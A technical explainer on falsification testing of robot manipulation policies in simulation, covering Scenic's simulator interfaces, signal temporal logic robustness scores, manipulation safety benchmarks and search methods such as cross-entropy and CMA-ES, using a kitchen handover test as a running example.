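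Vin and colleagues tested 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys, with only 25 runs for each number. At 16 toys, 11 runs failed (44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 63%). The decline in average performance as toys were added is more convincing than any single rate. The furniture also changed from run to run, so the averages do not show which layouts trapped the robot.

The other robot cases come from slides that Torfah and colleagues presented at the ROSCon conference in October 2024. The slides show that the connections worked and what kinds of failure occurred, but they include no failure rates or numbers of runs for these robots, so they don't show how common the failures were.

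One case again used Webots, with a Franka Panda arm and a controller that had learned by trial and error to reach a target past an obstacle. The controller's weak spot just beyond the obstacle is more notable because the team had used Scenic to generate both the training and test scenes.

In another test, the Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, had to fetch a bottle of water along a corridor with chairs in varying positions. The test ran in Gazebo and used ROS, the messaging software that connects the parts of many robots. Scenic sent messages specifying where to place objects and what the robot should do, and Gazebo sent back the state of the world. The robot sometimes hit chairs when it moved backwards or struggled to plan a path. Neither fault involves the arm, but the robot has to reach the bottle before it can pick it up.

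The home scene with the robot Spot ran in Habitat, Meta's simulator of indoor spaces, and was the most complex. The person reached towards the box on the bed and then walked to the living room, where Spot had to hand over the box. A second robot, Fetch, went back and forth outside that room, and Spot had to avoid it. Scenic controlled the person, which makes this the closest of the team's cases to the kitchen test. The scene also shows a drawback of long scenarios. When Spot's navigation failed in the bedroom, the run tested neither the handover nor Spot's ability to avoid Fetch. A tester interested in the handover would do better to start the scene with the box already in Spot's grip.

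*GzScenic* offers a simpler connection to Gazebo. Scenic needs an object's size before it can place it, and entering sizes by hand is tedious for a simulator with thousands of models. The tester instead lists the models by name in a short file, and GzScenic finds or downloads them, computes a rectangle around each one's collision shape and writes the Scenic classes. Only 12 of the 283 models that come with Gazebo use a shape the tool cannot process. After Scenic samples a scene, GzScenic writes a Gazebo world file and a separate list of positions for the robot and its waypoints.

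GzScenic produces only still scenes, so it offers no way to move a hand, and the tester has to write the code that starts the robot and gives it a task. It also inherited the two-dimensional geometry of the Scenic version it was built for. To put a cube on a table, the tester has to set the cube's height manually and allow both objects to collide. Scenic then does not reject scenes in which two cubes placed this way overlap on the table.

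### Manipulation in RoboSuite

RoboSuite is a toolkit for robot-arm tasks, built on the physics engine MuJoCo. Mandi connected it to Scenic during a 2025 summer project supervised by two of Scenic's developers. Mandi's *Introducing Scenic-RoboSuite Interface* (June 2025) describes a connection that could place Scenic's objects in RoboSuite but not yet read the state back. By late July, the connection worked in both directions.

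RoboSuite expects the commands for all robots together at each time step, whereas Scenic goes through the agents one at a time. Mandi explains that the interface therefore stores the commands as they arrive and sends them together. Otherwise, a scene with two arms could advance the physics twice in one Scenic step. Matching Scenic's steps to MuJoCo's was also difficult. At this stage, the arm could grasp and lift an object, but its performance varied between runs. The interface would have been of little use for falsification, because a dropped cube might have been caused by the interface itself.

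Mandi's last report, dated 29 September 2025, appears on UCSC OSPO's *simulation* (2026), a page of the open-source office at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It describes a working prototype in which pick-and-place had become consistent. RoboSuite needs a complete scene before it starts, but Scenic needs the objects' shapes to complete the scene. The interface described in the report therefore builds a temporary RoboSuite environment, extracts the shapes, gives them to Scenic and then builds the real simulation. Other features still worked intermittently, velocity tracking was incomplete, and Mandi did not consider the prototype ready for production.

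In Scenic, `Uniform` picks one of the listed values. One of the report's examples uses `Uniform(-0.2, 0.2)` for each of a cube's two coordinates, so the cube has only four possible positions, although the example is meant to give a different position in each run. `Range(-0.2, 0.2)` would cover the whole square.

The prototype has no simulated people, but it can run two arms with separate behaviours. A tester could use the second arm to stand in for the person's hand if the arm's reach and speed are roughly human.

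The Scenic team's summer projects for 2026 returned to driving. In their project list, Fremont and colleagues suggested two driving simulators as candidates for new interfaces, and the project that began in May concerned Scenic's library for roads. A new manipulation interface came from a separate effort that includes Sanjit Seshia, one of Scenic's creators. In *LIBERO-Infinity*, KE7 describes a tool that reads a task file from the LIBERO benchmark, writes a Scenic 3 program for it and runs the sampled scenes in MuJoCo through RoboSuite. The tool can vary the positions and appearance of objects, the camera, the lighting, the table's texture, the background, the clutter and the starting state of doors and drawers. The camera can shift by up to 10 cm and tilt by up to 15 degrees, and one to five unrelated objects can appear on the table. The tool can also pass the program to VerifAI to search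 for the worst scenes.

This is the most direct route described here for testing a VLA model on a still table, because the tool already handles the model's camera images and commands. But all eight kinds of variation are fixed before the robot moves, so the tester would still have to add the reaching hand. The position setting also keeps objects more than 10 cm apart, which excludes very tight clutter.

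When a hand is moving through the scene, it also matters how often the interface queries the model. KE7 notes that some VLA models output a batch of actions at once, 50 in the case of π0.5, and shows how to execute the whole batch before querying the model again. At 20 commands per second, a batch lasts 2.5 seconds. A hand moving at 1 m per second can cross the table in less than one second, so a person can complete a reach before the policy receives another image. If the interface requested a new batch at every step and used only its first action, the simulated robot would react to the hand much faster than a real robot that runs whole batches.

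### Choosing a simulator

*A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (Kaup, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) compares Gazebo, MuJoCo, Webots and six other frameworks by popularity, features, quality, usability and support for learning. Scenic users also have to consider how much of the interface between Scenic and a given simulator already exists.

| Simulator | Connection to Scenic | Reason to choose it | Work left for the kitchen test |
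|---|---|---|---|
| Webots | Part of Scenic, with moving agents | Least work to connect, and published examples | A model of the hand, and a link to the policy |
| Gazebo | GzScenic for still scenes; a ROS link shown in 2024 | Can test a robot's own ROS software | Moving the hand, and keeping the clocks aligned |
| Habitat | Shown in 2024 | Whole homes with people who walk and reach | Checking that the grip on the mug is realistic |
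| RoboSuite | Mandi's prototype and LIBERO-Infinity | Runs the tasks on which many VLA models have published scores | A hand or a stand-in for it |

Webots is a sensible choice for a conventional arm controller, and RoboSuite for a VLA model. With Gazebo, the clocks need particular care because the simulation may keep running while ROS messages are in transit unless the interface pauses it.

### Signs of a faulty interface

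Some faults are easy to notice because Scenic reports them. It raises an error when the simulator cannot create an object, for example because the object would be inside another one. It also warns the tester when a behaviour appears to be stuck, which happens if a loop contains no `wait` and so never lets time pass.

Silent faults are worse because they can be mistaken for results. According to its source code, Scenic's Webots interface skips any object that lacks a `webotsName` property and gives no warning. The mug and kettle classes in the kitchen program lack this property, so neither object would appear in the Webots simulation. Scenic would still choose a position for the mug that is clear of the kettle, but the arm would fail every time because the mug would be missing. If only the kettle were missing, the arm would perform misleadingly well. Looking at a rendered picture of the first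 few scenes catches both cases.

Failure in nearly every scene, including the easy ones, is usually a sign of an interface problem too. KE7's example code turns the camera image the right way up before passing it to the policy, because the simulator delivers it upside down. A tester who left out that line would be testing the policy on upside-down images. Testers can catch such errors by first running the policy on the standard benchmark scenes and checking whether it matches its published score.

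Object positions should be checked before the physics starts. Scenic gives an object's position as its centre, while a model in the simulator may measure from its base. For a mug 10 cm tall, the difference is 5 cm, enough for the mug to start above the table and fall, or to start halfway inside the table. The check takes a few lines of code that read every position back from the simulator and compare it with the sampled scene.

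Testers can find timing errors by halving the time step and running the same scenes again. Small changes in the results are normal, but a sharp change in the failure rate probably means the failures depend on the clocks. Scenic also includes a dummy simulator with no physics, in which objects can only drift upwards at a set rate. Testers can use it to check quickly whether a monitor or an interrupt fires at the right moment.

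Scenic can also save a run and replay it, stopping the replay with an error if any object's position or other changing property differs from the original. The tolerance is zero unless the tester raises it. This check stores about 100 bytes per object per step, so a 30-second run with six objects and a step of 0.1 seconds needs about 180 kB. A scripted arm is best for this check, because a VLA model's randomness would cause differences even if the simulator were repeatable.

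An interface can give repeatable results and still make the same error every time. RoboVerse's *mjlab integration (MuJoCo backend)* describes a stricter test for software built on a physics engine. The tester sends the same commands to the engine directly and through the software, and the two resulting movements should match. For the kitchen test, the tester could record the commands from one successful pick-and-place and replay them both ways.

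Comparing two different simulators is less conclusive. ASAM's *Monitors*, part of a standard for driving scenarios, warns that one scenario can end differently in different simulators because of their physics, their delays or a misreading of the scenario. Only a misreading is clearly an interface fault. If a mug slips in MuJoCo but not in Webots, the cause may be that the two simulators model friction differently.

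## Stating what counts as a failure

Once the interface works, each rollout produces a record of where the arm, the mug and the person's hand were at every time step. The tester still has to decide which records count as failures. The kitchen test has a 5 cm limit and a 30-second deadline, but no rule yet for how long the mug must stay on the tray.

### Signal temporal logic and its score

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal logic to measured quantities, such as distances and speeds. *Video2STL* (2026) credits Maler and Nickovic (2004) with the language, and Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) with the graded score that falsifiers use.

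The simplest formula compares a measurement with a limit, such as gap ≥ 0.05. A tester joins such comparisons with "not", "and" and "or", and adds time with three operators, each of which has a window from a to b seconds:

- G[a,b] φ, "always", holds if φ is true at every moment in the window.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually", holds if φ is true at some moment in the window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until", holds if ψ is true at some moment in the window and φ is true up to that moment.

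The score, or robustness value, follows from the parts of the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, where ρ(φ, t) is the score of φ at time t:

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the value of h at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
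| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) from t to t′; the score is the largest result |

The score of a whole run is the value at its start. A positive score means the run met the requirement, a negative score means it did not, and a score of zero is inconclusive.

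Suppose an "until" rule requires the arm to keep the mug's base at least 3 cm above the table until the mug is over the tray. At three successive readings, the base is 8, 7 and 5 cm above the table, so the height margins are 5, 4 and 2 cm. The mug is 20 cm short of the tray, then 8 cm short, then 3 cm inside its edge, so the tray margins are −20, −8 and 3 cm. Each reading's value is the smaller of its tray margin and the lowest height margin so far, which gives −20, −8 and 2 cm. The score is the largest of these values, 2 cm.

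Whether a run passes depends on the time window as well as the limit. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaked at 119.6 within the window and passed with a score of about 0.4, although the car went over 120 shortly afterwards. Similarly, if a rule about the person's hand covers only the first 20 seconds, a run still passes when the arm hits the hand in second 21 on its way back to rest.

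### The kitchen requirement, worked through

For the kitchen test, let gap be the distance between the surfaces of the gripper and the hand, which the scenario program already records. To keep the arithmetic short, the run lasts 20 seconds here instead of 30. The requirement has a safety part and a task part:

safety = G[0,20] (gap ≥ 0.05)

task = F[0,19] G[0,1] (the mug rests on the tray)

requirement = safety and task

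The "eventually" window ends at 19 so that the last one-second stretch still fits into the run. Suppose the record contains four readings of the gap:

| Gap (m) | Margin over 0.05 m |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | +0.07 |
| 0.07 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 0.09 | +0.04 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the safety part scores −0.01 m.

"Rests on the tray" also needs a number. One option is to require the mug's whole base to be inside the tray's edge and no more than 3 cm above the tray. If the mug stands on the tray for a second with its base 2 cm inside the nearest edge, the margins are 0.02 m and 0.03 m, and the smaller one counts. If no other second scores higher, the task part scores +0.02 m.

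The score for the whole requirement is −0.01 m, the smaller of −0.01 and +0.02. A benchmark that records only task success would count this run as a success because the arm delivered the mug, but a falsifier would report it as a counterexample because the gripper came within 4 cm of the person's hand. The third reading alone determined the score, and some search methods use the time at which that reading occurred.

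The score doesn't measure how long a violation lasts or how soon a goal is reached, both of which may matter to a tester. An arm that spends five seconds at 4 cm gets the same −0.01 as one that passes through that distance in an instant. A mug that reaches the tray after 3 seconds scores no better than one that arrives after 18. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that other versions of the score measure time, such as how long before a deadline an event occurs.

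Keeping the two parts separate also prevents task failures from dominating the search. If the arm leaves the mug 40 cm from the tray, the task part scores about −0.40, and so does the whole requirement, however the arm behaved around the hand. A search for the lowest combined score will therefore collect scenes in which the arm never moves the mug, and may provide no information about how the arm behaves near the person.

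The 5 cm limit also needs a basis. *Video2STL* describes a variant of STL in which such numbers are parameters fitted to expert demonstrations. This is a reasonable way to find out how far a careful operator stays from a hand, but it doesn't show what distance is safe.

### When one quantity hides another

Suppose the tester adds a rule that the grip force on the mug must stay below 20 N. In one run, the hand margin is 0.02 m and the force peaks at 15 N, leaving a margin of 5 N. The combined score is the smaller of the two margins, 0.02. The force could rise to 19.9 N without changing that score, so the search could not detect that the gripper was close to crushing the mug.

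If the tester measures the gap in millimetres instead, the margins are 20 and 5, and the score is 5. The force margin now sets the score, and the gripper could move 15 mm closer to the hand without changing it. The unit never affects whether a run passes, but it does affect which hazard the search targets.

Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, and measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the mismatch 60 times larger.

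Adding a condition to a requirement can make violations harder to find. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) gave a widely used optimiser 50 attempts at violating a requirement on engine speed, with 2,500 simulations each, and 12 attempts found a counterexample. After they added a condition on road speed, none did. The original counterexample still violated the longer requirement, but the added condition had changed the score that guided the search.

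The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a known range, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) calculates the range from each signal's limits. For example, if speed runs from 0 to 120 and must stay below 50, the margin runs from −70 to 50.

Scaling still requires judgement, because the tester's choice of range can change which margin determines the score. In the kitchen, suppose the force can vary over 40 N, so the force margin becomes 5/40 = 0.125. If the tester takes the range of the gap as 0.5 m, the hand margin becomes 0.04 and determines the score because it is smaller. With a range of 0.1 m, the hand margin becomes 0.2, so the force margin determines the score.

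Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the numbers. Their method repeatedly chooses one part of the requirement to try to violate, based on its progress with each part, and changing the units had almost no effect on its results. For two rules joined by "and", a tester can get much the same benefit by running a separate search for each, because violating either rule violates the whole requirement. This does not work for a rule such as "if the hand is within 20 cm, the arm must move slowly". The rule is broken only when the hand is close and the arm is fast at the same moment, so the search has to consider both. Zhang and colleagues note that most industrial requirements have this trigger-and-response form.

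Masking can also happen between terms that use the same unit. If the mug's height allowance were 2 mm instead of 3 cm, the task score could not exceed +0.002 m, and every successful run that kept well clear of the hand would get that same score, whether it had 1 cm to spare or 7 cm. With the 3 cm allowance, however, an arm holding the mug just above the tray for a second also passes, so the tester has to check separately that the gripper has let go.

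### When the score is flat

Conditions such as "grasped" or "touching" are either true or false. If the tester scores them as +1 and −1, a gripper that closes 1 mm from the mug gets the same −1 as one that closes 20 cm away. The score therefore guides the search no better than a plain pass or fail.

Ernst and Fejlek saw this with a requirement that involved a car's gear, which takes only the values 1 to 4. The score was constant over large regions of the input space, so the optimiser almost always stopped immediately.

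A tester can often replace the fact with a distance. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines margins for many spatial relations. The margin for "close to" is the allowed distance minus the actual one, and the margin for "enclosed in" depends on how far the object's outermost point lies inside the container's boundary. The paper also uses a signed clearance, which is the distance between two objects when they are apart and the negative of the overlap depth when they intersect. The definitions assume convex shapes, so a mug with a handle needs an approximation.

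However, the distance between the fingers and the object is only a proxy for a grasp. Fingers 1 mm from the smooth side of a wide mug may be less likely to lift it than fingers 1 cm from the handle. It is safer to use the distance to guide the search and to judge failure by whether the robot grasped the object.

### Rules built from yes/no facts

Many manipulation frameworks define failure using yes/no facts, without margins. This makes them less useful for guiding a search, but their results are easier to interpret.

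The simplest check one action at a time. Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation*, apply the idea behind QuickCheck to a Toyota Human Support Robot in Gazebo. A generator places household objects in random poses on a surface, the robot performs an action, and a set of functions checks the result. For picking up an object there are five properties:

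- The object was near the robot beforehand.
- The robot reported that it had finished.
- The object moved.
- The object ended up in the gripper.
- No other object changed position.

The pattern of passes and failures helps locate the fault. If a cup has left the table but is not in the gripper, the robot probably lifted it and then dropped it on the floor.

Sohail and colleagues score an action by the share of its properties that hold, then average over actions and scenes. A pick that knocks the kettle over but does everything else right scores 0.8, the same as one whose only failure is not reporting completion. Looking at each property separately is better for safety. The checks also compare the world before and after the action, so they would miss a gripper that passes 1 cm from someone's hand without touching it.

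Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender (2025), in *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems*, specify when such checks must hold. Their language is close to English, so people who don't read logic can review it. A pick-and-place test requires that the object is at the pick-up area before the robot starts, that the robot does not collide with the placing area during the action, and that the object is at the placing area at the end.

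Longer sequences need a temporal logic. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses LTLf, a logic for finite runs that has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" and works on true/false facts. Its ten templates cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, unstable grips, spills and contamination from raw food. The grip template requires every grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object.

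Applying that template literally gives wrong verdicts. A run that ends while the arm still holds the object correctly would count as a violation because the object was never released. A run in which the object slips out of the gripper might pass because the slip counts as a release. Huang and colleagues therefore expanded the ten templates into 20 rules. They set five-second limits on events that must follow and added a check that an object leaving the gripper had genuinely been released. In many places they also used a "weak until", which does not require the awaited event ever to happen.

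*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns similar formulas into automata, small state machines that read facts from the simulator at every step. One rule is that a jar must stay on the table until the robot has closed it. The automaton starts in a waiting state. If the robot closes the jar, the rule no longer applies. If the jar leaves the table while it is open, the automaton enters a violation state and stays there. SafeManip's automata can reset once the robot has recovered, so they also count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

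The facts depend on thresholds, which deserve as much attention as the formulas. In ManiGuard, an object counts as dropped only when it is near the floor, so a mug that falls 20 cm onto the table and stays upright does not count as dropped. A liquid counts as spilled once more than 15% has left its container. SafeManip's default tolerance for forbidden contact is 20 frames, or one second. That may suit a gripper brushing against a cupboard, but it is far too long for contact with a person.

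ManiGuard also does not count any violation that occurs before the robot first touches an object involved in the task, because the initial scene may have caused it. This rule affected no rollouts in ManiGuard's experiments. In the kitchen test, however, it would mean not counting a violation in which the arm came too close to the hand on its way to the mug.

### How often successful runs break the rules

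ManiGuard has 200 household tasks, each with a standard version and four altered ones. Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000 rollouts. Among the four VLA models they fine-tuned on safe demonstrations, between 6% and 21% of successful rollouts violated the safety rules. Two of these models, π0 and π0.5, had nearly equal success rates (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 violated the rules in 23.8% of all its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

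A low violation rate can also mean that the robot did very little. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 violated the rules in 22% of rollouts, but it touched a relevant object in only 41%, and 54% of the rollouts with such contact were unsafe. After fine-tuning, it touched a relevant object in 84% of rollouts and 21% of those were unsafe, which gives an overall rate of about 18%. The overall rate fell by only about a fifth, even though the share of unsafe rollouts among those with contact fell by more than half.

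SafeManip accounts for inactivity by dividing violations by triggered events, the moments when a rule begins to apply. A policy that grasps ten objects and lets one slip has 0.1 violations per event, while a policy that grasps one object and lets it slip has 1.0, although each had one violation.

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, with 50 rollouts per task. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its rollouts. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones, but successful ones still had 7 to 41 violations per thousand events. For plating and serving food, the violation rate was higher among successful rollouts (about 0.10) than among all rollouts (about 0.06).

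Whether more successful policies are also safer depends on the benchmark. On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations per event (correlation −0.99). On RoboCasa365 they had more (+0.66), but with only five policies this could easily be chance. A more informative comparison is between three ways of training the same GR00T model. Its success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7% while violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, so the training changes that improved task success did not make each risky moment safer.

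The largest gap comes from tests that continue after the task is done. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulation for five more seconds with the robot held still. This detects failures such as an orange that reaches a plate and then rolls off, or a bottle that slides from a shelf. Of the 97 tasks in SafeStage, 30 concern such final states, 40 concern the movement itself, and 27 start with a hazard already in place, such as a bottle standing on the can that the robot has to move.

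Four policies completed 33.7% of rollouts but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. In the final-state tasks, about 84% of the successes were unsafe.

This figure is much higher than ManiGuard's 6–21%, partly because every SafeStage task offers a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal. The policies also had no training on the benchmark. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often a robot would cause harm in a real kitchen.

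A robot told only to put the can on the plate has not been asked to save the bottle, so Luo and colleagues tested whether describing the specific hazard in the instruction would help. Success fell to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%, so missing information was not the main problem. Peng and colleagues instead included the safety rule in the instructions during fine-tuning. For π0.5, among rollouts in which the robot acted, the safe share rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks with stacked objects.

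These results depend on the accuracy of the automatic verdicts. Luo and colleagues had people judge 240 videos without seeing the evaluator's output. The reviewers agreed with 96% of the violations the evaluator reported, and the evaluator detected 99% of the violations the reviewers saw, though brief contacts are hard to spot on video. Huang and colleagues confirmed all 81 violations that SafeManip found in human demonstrations. They checked only 19 cases that it had passed, so there is much less evidence about the violations it misses.

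### Hazards that resist a formula

Some gaps in a requirement are easy to close. An arm that rushes at a hand and stops 6 cm short meets the kitchen rule, but few people would be comfortable sitting opposite it. The tester can make the required distance grow with the arm's speed, for example 5 cm plus 3 cm for every 0.1 m per second. This makes the formula longer, but the simulator already provides the distance and speed.

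Other hazards depend on what an object is. A robot that touches raw chicken and then a clean bowl makes the same movements as one that touches two clean bowls. SafeManip catalogues 262 kinds of objects and fixtures and 60 properties, such as "raw" or "fragile", so that one rule covers every object with a given property. But an object's properties don't always determine whether an action is safe. Luo and colleagues give the example of placing a hammer in a bin with something fragile, which may be safe or unsafe depending on the path, the clearance and where the hammer comes to rest.

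Failures are hardest to define when the simulator has no quantity to measure them by. A standard rigid-body simulation won't show a hairline crack in a mug, a burn from hot coffee or a person's alarm at a sudden movement. A tester can sometimes measure a substitute, such as impact speed for cracks, but has to set a limit for it using evidence from outside the simulation. Peng and colleagues point out more generally that a "safe" verdict means only that the run broke none of the written rules.

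A rule that works in simulation may be impossible to check on a real robot. SafeManip, ManiGuard and SafeStage read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, data that the policies themselves never receive. *STeP* (2026) uses STL scores to monitor a robot and replan while it works. On a physical arm, such scores have to be computed from sensor readings. Suppose a camera system estimates the gap between gripper and hand with an error of up to 2 cm. To be sure the arm stayed at least 5 cm away, the tester must require a measured gap of at least 7 cm, which will fail some runs where the true gap was 6 cm.

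Peng and colleagues tested three of their policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm, using 12 combinations of policy and test condition with 30 rollouts per combination in each setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The automaton could not read the real scene, so a human operator judged the physical runs. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the change of judge, and some from differences in physics or scene setup.

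## Searching when every run gets a graded score

With a graded score, looking for a counterexample becomes a minimisation problem. Let θ be the values that the search may choose, such as the kettle's position and the moment the hand starts to move. Let Θ be all the permitted combinations, and let ρ(θ) be the robustness value of the resulting run. The problem is then to

minimise ρ(θ) over all θ in Θ.

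The search can stop at the first counterexample, where ρ(θ) < 0.

The score is hard to minimise. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that its nested minimums and maximums make it neither smooth nor convex. In the kitchen, moving the kettle by 1 mm can make the arm go round the other side of it, which makes the score jump. Falsifiers therefore mostly use methods that need only each run's score, not its derivatives.

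The tester first has to represent anything that varies during the run as a short list of numbers. For example, the search can set the hand's speed at five evenly spaced moments and interpolate between them. In the car test with the speed limit of 120, seven numbers describe the throttle and three describe the brake, so the search has ten dimensions.

### Sampling without feedback

Random sampling ignores the scores. If a fraction p of scenes fail, it needs 1/p rollouts on average to find a failure, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For p = 1%, that is 100 and 300 rollouts. These counts depend only on p, not on the number of parameters.

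Random points leave gaps and clusters. Low-discrepancy sampling uses a fixed sequence that spreads points more evenly. The Halton sequence, for example, starts with the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 for the first parameter. For a hand that starts to move between 1 and 6 seconds into the run, these fractions give start times of 3.5, 2.25, 4.75 and 1.625 seconds. The second parameter uses thirds and ninths, the third uses fifths, and so on through the prime numbers. The sequence works less well with many parameters. The sixth and seventh use thirteenths and seventeenths, so their values rise together through the first 12 scenes.

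### Learning from earlier runs

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring ones, and fits a new distribution to them. Suppose it searches over two quantities in the kitchen, the time t at which the hand starts to move and the kettle's position x along the table. The mug always stands 13 cm in front of the kettle, and everything else is fixed. The score is the smallest gap between gripper and hand, minus 5 cm. All the numbers below are invented.

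The first batch has eight scenes, drawn uniformly:

| t (s) | x (m) | Score (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.52 | +16 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | +12 |
| 2.7 | −0.10 | +9 |
| 3.3 | 0.05 | +5 |
| 3.9 | −0.35 | +10 |
| 4.5 | 0.24 | +3 |
| 5.1 | −0.02 | +6 |
| 5.8 | −0.60 | +15 |

The three lowest scores are 3, 5 and 6 cm. In those scenes t averages 4.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.75, and x averages 0.09 m with a standard deviation of 0.11. The search draws the second batch from normal distributions with these means and standard deviations. Its three best scenes are (4.0, 0.17), (4.6, 0.12) and (3.7, 0.10), with scores of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.1 cm. The new averages are 4.1 seconds and 0.13 m, and the standard deviations shrink to 0.37 seconds and 0.03 m. The third scene in the third batch, with t = 4.2 and x = 0.15, scores −0.6 cm, so the search has found a counterexample after 19 rollouts.

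The example also shows how the method can miss failures. After two batches, the search covers only a few centimetres of table. If the arm also came too close to a hand that moved at 1.5 seconds, this search would almost certainly miss that failure. Testers can slow the narrowing by mixing the old distribution into the new one, or they can restart the search several times.

Simulated annealing changes one scene a little at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score by Δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. It accepts a change that is 2 cm worse 61% of the time when T is 4 cm, but less than 2% of the time when T is 0.5 cm. Accepting worse scores early lets the search climb out of a dip in the score that never goes below zero.

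Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untested scene, this model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. One common rule picks the scene with the lowest μ − 2σ. Suppose the model predicts 2 cm for one scene, with an uncertainty of 0.5 cm, and 4 cm for another, with an uncertainty of 3 cm. The rule gives 1 cm and −2 cm, so the search tests the second scene next, although its predicted score is higher. The usual model assumes that similar scenes have similar scores, which is often wrong where a tiny shift decides whether the gripper catches the mug's handle.

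CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also draws batches and moves towards the best scenes, but it learns how the parameters depend on each other. Suppose a late reach is dangerous only when the kettle is far to the right, and an early one only when it is far to the left. The dangerous scenes then form a slanted strip. A search that treats the reach time t and the kettle position x separately has to cover a rectangle around the strip, while CMA-ES can stretch its distribution along the strip. It also adjusts its step size, and it uses only the ranking of the scores, so one extreme score cannot distort the search.

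The methods differ in what they store and in how many rollouts they need. The last column gives rules of thumb.

| Method | Stored between rollouts | Computing cost besides the rollouts | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | None | As a baseline, or when failures are common |
| Halton | The position in the sequence | None | A first look at about six parameters or fewer |
| Cross-entropy | One distribution, often separate for each parameter | Very low | Batches on several simulators, with one main danger zone |
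| Simulated annealing | The current scene and the temperature | Very low | Fast rollouts and a bumpy score |
| Bayesian optimisation | Every scene and its score | Rises about eightfold when the number of runs doubles | Slow rollouts, few parameters, a budget of up to several hundred |
| CMA-ES | A centre, a step size and a covariance matrix | Low | Numerical parameters that interact, and a budget of hundreds or more |

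### How VerifAI searches a Scenic program

VerifAI, the toolkit that joins falsification to Scenic, offers all of these except CMA-ES. The tester marks the values that it may choose:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'          # cross-entropy
param reachStart = VerifaiRange(1, 6)    # VerifAI chooses
param lamp = Range(0.3, 1.0)             # Scenic still draws
```

For each scene, VerifAI proposes a value for `reachStart`, and Scenic draws the remaining random values and checks the requirements. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides each range into intervals. Whenever a run scores below a threshold, the sampler becomes somewhat more likely to draw from the intervals that contained that run's values.

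If Scenic rather than VerifAI draws the lamp's brightness, and the brightness affects the policy, two runs with the same `reachStart` can get different scores, and the search may attribute the lamp's effect to timing. The kitchen program places the kettle with `new Point in area`, which VerifAI can't control, so the tester has to write the two coordinates as separate ranges. For the mug, the search can vary the angle and the number u from the ring formula. Nearly every combination of the two gives a valid scene, which helps because the search learns little from proposals that Scenic rejects.

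Kim (2023), in *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming*, describes the parallel and multi-objective versions of VerifAI. The parallel version runs different scenes in several simulators at once. This works well for random and Halton sampling, because no scene depends on an earlier score. A search that learns from scores becomes slightly less efficient, because it has to propose new scenes before the running ones finish. Kim measured the benefit on seven scenarios, as a speed-up and as a narrower confidence interval. The interval for a failure rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so five times as many runs in an hour cut its width to about 45% of what it was.

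The multi-objective version keeps a separate score for each requirement and ranks the requirements by importance in what its developers call a rulebook. If the rulebook ranks the hand rule first, a run that breaks that rule by 1 cm is a more serious failure than one that keeps it but leaves the mug 40 cm from the tray. A single combined score would rank the two runs in the opposite order. This version compares each margin only with other margins for the same rule, so the units no longer matter. The tester can also leave two rules unranked. If one run does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, neither run is better or worse overall.

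VerifAI also has a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The sampler favours intervals that have produced the most serious violations, but also returns to those it has rarely tried. This makes it less likely than cross-entropy to settle on a single kind of failure.

### What the ARCH-COMP competition shows

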